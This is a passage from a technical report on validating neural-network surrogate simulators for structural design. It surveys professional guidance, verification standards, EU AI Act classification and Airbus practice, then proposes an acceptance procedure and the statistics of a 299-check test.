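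The ten were mostly well-known papers on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, where very fast conventional methods exist, so the results may not carry over to a complicated building. McGreivy and Hakim left solid mechanics out of their review and say it is unclear whether the same problems occur there. Their 79% is therefore not an estimate for structural engineering, although some structural studies raise similar questions.

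The abstract of the pressure-vessel study, for example, gives the 9.2-fold gain over plain multigrid, while the gain over the best of the three solvers was 1.55-fold. Sun and colleagues report both results in full. They also say that the network alone is about 177 times faster than the solver, which takes 2.30 seconds per vessel. But the solver reduced the imbalance to 0.1% of the load, and the network left 2.1%. The solver would have needed 12 steps instead of 20 to reach 1%, so a comparison at equal imbalance would give a smaller factor, though probably still a large one.

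Training the pressure-vessel network took 29.4 hours. Starting the best solver from the network's prediction saves about 0.8 seconds per vessel, so an engineer would have to analyse roughly 130,000 vessels to recover the training time. An engineer who accepts the network's predictions without running the solver would have to analyse about 46,000 vessels.

Chang and Cheng's comparison may have a similar weakness, because they tested NeuralSim only against Robot and other networks. A simpler model might predict the drift about as well and would need no training data. The joints in their solver model could probably barely rotate, as the trial with the engineer suggested. If so, each column resists sideways movement with a stiffness of about 12EI/h³, where h is the storey height, E the stiffness of the steel and I the column's resistance to bending. Adding up the column stiffnesses gives one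 spring per storey in each direction, as in the two-storey frame in the first section. With a third spring per storey for twisting, a ten-storey building has only 30 unknown displacements, which a computer can find in well under a second.

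## Professional checks, standards and responsibility

An engineer who signs off a frame is responsible for it, whether the drift ratios came from a solver, a network or a hand calculation. Engineers Europe, a federation of national engineering bodies, restated this principle in July 2026 in its *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI*. The authority to certify work is personal, and an engineer cannot delegate it to a tool. Engineers should approve only work they understand well enough to justify from engineering principles, evidence and standards.

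Justifying a result is harder with a learned simulator than with a solver. A solver's result follows from equilibrium and stated assumptions, but a network's prediction has to be supported by test results or a separate check of the answer. Published guidance covers checking answers in much more detail than how many test results are enough.

### Guidance from engineering institutions

The Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE), a British professional body, advises firms that adopt AI. Its *Implementing AI in structural engineering* lists the risk of error when an AI designs structural elements, and suggests that a senior engineer review the AI's designs. Firms that write their own programs should document the algorithms, data preparation and evaluation methods. They also need a way for staff to report safety concerns, and must be able to shut down an unsafe tool and trace the projects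 that may contain its errors.

This guidance covers AI that designs structural elements but does not mention learned simulators, so engineers have to work out how it applies to these simulators. A senior engineer can spot an oddly thin column on a drawing, but no one can tell by looking at a frame that its drift is 3% over the limit when the network predicted 7% under, as in the earlier example of 1,000 frames. To catch that error, the reviewer needs a solver run or an independent calculation.

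IStructE also advises firms to plan for each tool's retirement. Its example is software that designs to the current Eurocodes, which a firm may have to withdraw when the second generation takes effect. Whether a learned simulator remains usable after a code change depends on its output. NeuralSim's pass/fail output has a drift limit of 0.015 built in, so a new limit would make that output useless. Its predicted drift ratios would still be usable unless the new code also changed the earthquake loads.

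IStructE also asks whether the task is simple enough to do without AI. It may be for NeuralSim's buildings, since a model with three springs per storey might predict their drift about as well as NeuralSim does.

IStructE's guidance on calculation software, *Calculation models* (Lockhart, 2026), covers hand calculations, finite-element analysis and automated design in one framework, and makes independent verification central. The accompanying form, the *Calculation model design and check certificate*, records that the designer has checked the calculations, a technical manager has reviewed them and a checker has found the data and methods suitable. The checks range from spot checks on critical elements to a detailed check of every element.

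A firm could use this form for a frame sized with a network, but spot checks would be a weak choice because they concentrate on the members an engineer expects to be critical, and the network's largest error may be elsewhere.

A companion page in IStructE's *Calculation models* series deals only with language models. It tells checkers to treat a language model's work as they would a graduate's. It also discusses the stricter categories of check for British trunk roads and bridges, which require independent people, processes and tools. The checker should not use the designer's language model, or any product built on it, because both would have the same blind spots.

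A checker who runs the designer's learned simulator will get the same errors as the designer. A second simulator trained on the same solver runs may make different errors, but it will reproduce any mistakes in those runs. Re-analysis with the original solver model will also reproduce them, so a fully independent check needs a model that someone else has built.

### Three tiers of risk

Engineers Europe recommends matching the checks to the possible harm. Its note covers AI in general and focuses mostly on language models, so the last column of this table is an interpretation.

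| Risk | Uses named in the note | Recommended controls | Comparable use of a learned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Formatting text, summarising non-critical information | Basic review | Showing students how a frame sways |
| Medium | Preliminary analysis, technical summaries | Review by a competent engineer, with cross-checks against known data, calculations or standards | Comparing rough layouts before sizing the members |
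| High | Anything that influences design decisions, safety-critical elements, compliance or sign-off | Formal verification and validation, traceable data and assumptions, independent review | Choosing sections, or passing a frame against a drift limit |

Design search is hard to place in a single tier because it is a form of preliminary analysis, but a search that discards 99,980 of 100,000 frames plainly influences the design. A strict reading of the note puts it in the high tier. If the network wrongly rejects a good frame, the client pays for more steel, but wrongly accepting a bad one can endanger people. Re-analysis catches the dangerous error for the checks it covers, so it makes sense to put most of the effort into re-analysis.

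The note also warns that many AI systems are probabilistic. A trained simulator usually gives the same drift when it is rerun on the same frame, but this consistency is not evidence that the drift is correct.

### Standards for simulation

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes the main standard for verifying and validating structural simulations, VVUQ 10, formerly V&V 10. "UQ" stands for uncertainty quantification, which ASME's *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification (VVUQ)* describes as finding out how variations in a model's parameters affect its results. Analysts test the program, estimate the numerical error in the particular calculation, and compare the results with experiments.

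Analysts estimate a solver's numerical error by refining the mesh, but a network has no equivalent procedure. Adding training runs or enlarging the network often reduces the average error but does not guarantee that the prediction for a particular frame will approach the solver's answer. VVUQ 10 therefore suits the solver runs used to train a learned simulator better than the simulator itself.

The same is true of the European rules. Eurocode 3, the standard for steel structures, covers design assisted by finite-element analysis in EN 1993-1-14. An engineer can apply this part to the training runs and to re-analysis, but not to a network, which has no elements or mesh.

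Other standards take into account how much a decision depends on the model. NASA-STD-7009 sets requirements for models and simulations and includes a credibility assessment, according to the engineering company Quest Global. Quest Global also reproduces a chart from Britain's military aviation regulator that plots a simulation's influence on a decision against the consequences of that decision. ASME's standard for medical devices, VVUQ 40, uses the same two factors. ASME (2026) says a model's credibility should be proportionate to how much people rely on it and how much harm a wrong decision could do.

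The collapse of a building frame does the same harm however the engineer chose the sections, but how much the engineer relies on a network can vary greatly. A network that only shortlists frames for re-analysis needs far less evidence behind it than one whose predictions go straight into the final calculations.

### Standards for machine learning

ASME has a subcommittee on machine learning, VVUQ 70, but ASME's March 2026 list of standards contains none from that group. The subcommittee's chair, Joshua Kaizer of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, described its difficulties in a conference talk. In *Credibility Assessment Framework for Machine Learned Models, Revisited*, Kaizer (2025) asks why neural networks should need different rules from physics-based models, given that engineers have fitted curves to data for over a century. He also objects that existing frameworks depend on experience,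 so they may miss new kinds of error. His proposed framework starts from conditions that any credible model must meet and treats a physics-based model as a special case in which more is known than the data alone reveal.

ASME's VVUQ 60.1, a guideline for choosing physics simulation software, covers products based on either theory or empirical data, so its scope includes learned simulators. It can help a firm decide whether a product suits a task, but following it does not establish that the product's predictions are accurate.

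In *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025) make 16 more specific recommendations, adapted from the practices of conventional simulation. They ask developers to state the model's purpose and the conditions under which it was validated and will be used. From such a statement, an engineer could see that the version of NeuralSim trained on buildings of 4 to 7 storeys needs new evidence before it is used for a 10-storey building.

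There is still no agreed method for judging surrogate models. Kirsch, Fathi and Rider wrote in *Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-based Surrogate Model Prediction* (2024) that best practices were "not yet established". Semenova, in *Case for a unified surrogate modelling framework in the age of AI* (2025), found no common standard for choosing training data, models or measures of accuracy. Without such a standard, an engineer can't easily compare the error figures of two competing products.

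The situation is similar at NAFEMS, the simulation association. At its 2025 congress, Found and Allen (2025) of TWI, an engineering research organisation, presented tests of commercial and open-source surrogates against finite-element analysis of a cracked pipe. They said engineers still had to work out when such models are a suitable alternative. Groza (2025), reporting on a panel at the same congress with speakers from Rolls-Royce, Siemens Energy and others, lists data quality and model verification among the critical concerns.

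Aviation has come closest to a usable rule. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its outputs. If people rely on its outputs in safety-related work without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. Similarly, a structural engineer could re-analyse every final design or, failing that, produce evidence that the network is reliable enough without re-analysis.

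EASA's detailed rules are unfinished. It proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 and released another concept paper for comment in June 2026. *AI-based Tooling* (2026), from ELISA, a project on open-source software for safety-critical systems, lists a joint European and American aviation standard, ED-324/ARP6983, as planned for the end of 2026. It also mentions a draft international standard, ISO 22440, with an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

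### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires accuracy and robustness only from AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. Setinek and colleagues, who measured how networks fail outside their training range, write that robustness outside that range is becoming a legal requirement under this article. A program for designing buildings will usually not be classified as high-risk, so the requirement will usually not apply to it.

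A system can qualify as high-risk through product law. To do so, it must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, and the product must require assessment by an outside body. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe that list as exhaustive. The list includes machinery, lifts and pressure equipment, but not buildings.

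A network that helps to design a pressure vessel is a harder case. Pressure vessels are on the list, and an error could make the vessel burst. But the draft guidelines describe a safety component as something that is, or is intended to be, part of the product, and design software is not part of the vessel. A network built into a crane to stop dangerous lifts would be much more likely to qualify.

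An amendment of July 2026 narrowed the definition of a safety component. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that a system has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks. Systems meant solely to assist users, optimise performance or automate work do not count. However, the new definition, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, still includes components whose failure endangers people or property. A design tool's failure could do so, and the best argument for exempting it is therefore that it is not a component of a listed product. The Commission wrote its draft before this amendment, which leaves some doubt about the details.

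The other way into the class is through a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, these include safety components in the management and operation of critical infrastructure. Cuatrecasas, another law firm, says the draft guidelines require the system to directly protect the infrastructure's physical integrity. A network that closes a road bridge when it predicts an overload might meet that test, but one used to design the bridge probably would not, because design is neither management nor operation.

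Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the duties for Annex III uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Neither date matters for an ordinary building-design tool. But if the tool counts as an AI system under the Act, a firm that uses it has a lighter duty to support its staff's understanding of AI.

### How Airbus tests a stress surrogate

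*Towards certification* (Lacasa, Pardo and colleagues, 2024) gives a detailed account of a company's own checks in aircraft design. It describes ten steps that Airbus and the Technical University of Madrid developed for validating a network. The network takes 26 inputs describing the loads and location on a fuselage, and predicts how close the structure is to each of six kinds of failure, on a scale from 0 (extreme risk) to 5.

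On about a million test cases, R² for one kind of failure was 0.999, but a few cases had very large errors, and some of these made the structure look safer than it was. A normal distribution fitted to the errors would have badly underestimated how often this happens, so the researchers estimated the spread by resampling the errors. They found that about 5% of true values were more than 0.045 below the prediction, which is the unsafe direction, although most of those errors may be too small to matter.

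Lacasa and colleagues also sorted the errors by location. The errors varied much more for a few of the stringers, which are stiffeners running along the fuselage, than for the rest, so engineers knew where to add data or examine the physics. In another step, they shuffled the values of one input at a time to see how much worse the predictions became. This would reveal the flaw in the network described earlier, which learned to predict a beam's sag from its span alone. Shuffling the depths would not change its predictions, and any engineer would know that was wrong.

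A further step tests the split between training and test data. For each test case, the program measures the distance to the nearest training case at the same location and compares it with the usual distances among the training cases. A test case that is unusually far away lies in a gap in the training data, and one that is unusually close is nearly a copy of a training case.

The check can fail when the training data are full of near-copies, as in the earlier one-storey frame example, because test cases that are just as close to the training data then look normal. Splitting the data by project avoids this.

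Airbus has a working group on surrogates for loads and stress, so work on learned simulators extends beyond universities. But Airbus is one company in a heavily regulated industry, and its practice doesn't show how building designers check learned simulators or how often their checks miss an error.

### An acceptance procedure

The steps below combine the published guidance with the evidence on how these networks fail. They are meant for a firm that wants to size steel frames with a network trained on solver runs.

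1. State the range. Write down what the network is for, and the geometries, loads, materials and section sizes in its training data. Include combinations, such as whether any storey has only strong columns. Record the solver model, the mesh and any code limits built into the outputs, and make the program refuse frames outside the range.
2. Test it on whole projects that played no part in training. For each code limit, report how often the network passes a frame that the solver fails, and the largest understatement.
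3. Do hand checks. Doubling the loads on a linear frame should double the predicted displacements, and a mirrored frame should give mirrored results. Compare a few drifts with a simple formula as well.
4. Re-analyse every final design with the solver, under all the load cases the code requires. Include the checks that the network does not predict, such as member strength and buckling.
5. Have someone else review the design, using a separately built model for the most important structures. This is the step most likely to catch an error in the original solver model, such as the one that sank Sleipner A.
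6. Monitor the network in use. Record the difference between prediction and solver for each final design, and stop using the network if the errors grow or lean towards the unsafe side. Test it again after any retraining or change of code.

A short hand calculation can show that a network's prediction is wrong. Suppose a storey 3 metres high has no walls or bracing and carries 400 kN of sideways load on ten columns, each of which takes 4 kN to move by 1 mm if its ends cannot rotate. The storey should move by at least 400/40 = 10 mm, a drift ratio of 1/300. Real joints rotate a little, which makes the drift larger, so if the network predicts 1/600, the prediction is wrong.

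Monitoring takes little extra work, because step 4 already produces the solver results. Unlike a random test set, it also measures the error on the designs the search selects.

### Why 299 checks

A firm that wants to skip re-analysis needs evidence that unsafe errors are rare. Call it an unsafe error when the network passes a final design that the solver fails. If a share p of designs has such an error, the chance of finding none in n independent checks is

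(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true rate is p = 1%, the chance of a clean run is 5.004% for 298 checks and 4.95% for 299. A true rate of 1% or more would therefore give a clean run of 299 checks less than 5% of the time, which is what it means to show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%.

The calculation assumes that the 299 designs are independent random draws from the designs the firm will use the network on. If the firm means to use the network in a search, it should run the whole search on 299 different buildings and check the winning design from each. Frames with random sections would not represent the designs that a search selects, and 299 load cases on one frame would not be independent, because an error in one case is likely to recur in the others. At 13 seconds per run, the solver would take about 65 minutes to check 299 buildings like NeuralSim's, and the result would apply only to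 buildings like those in the sample.

The firm also has to set the number of checks in advance. If it wants to allow for one unsafe error, it needs 473 checks from the start. If it finds an error at check 200, it cannot start again with the same network and report only the error-free run that follows. If it retrains the network after an error, it needs to check 299 new designs.

The test is hard to pass even for a fairly good network. If the true rate is 0.5%, half the permitted rate, the chance of a clean run is only 22%. At a true rate of 0.1%, it is 74%.

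A rate just under 1% is still high for a safety check, since a firm that designs 200 frames a year could expect unsafe errors in up to two of them. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes 2,995 checks with no unsafe errors.

For ordinary frames, it is therefore simpler to re-analyse each final design. The firm would have to design 300 buildings before skipping that step saved any solver time. Slower runs make both re-analysis and the 299-check test more burdensome. Mistral's crash simulations took 220 processor-core hours on average, so 299 checks of that length would need about 66,000 core hours.
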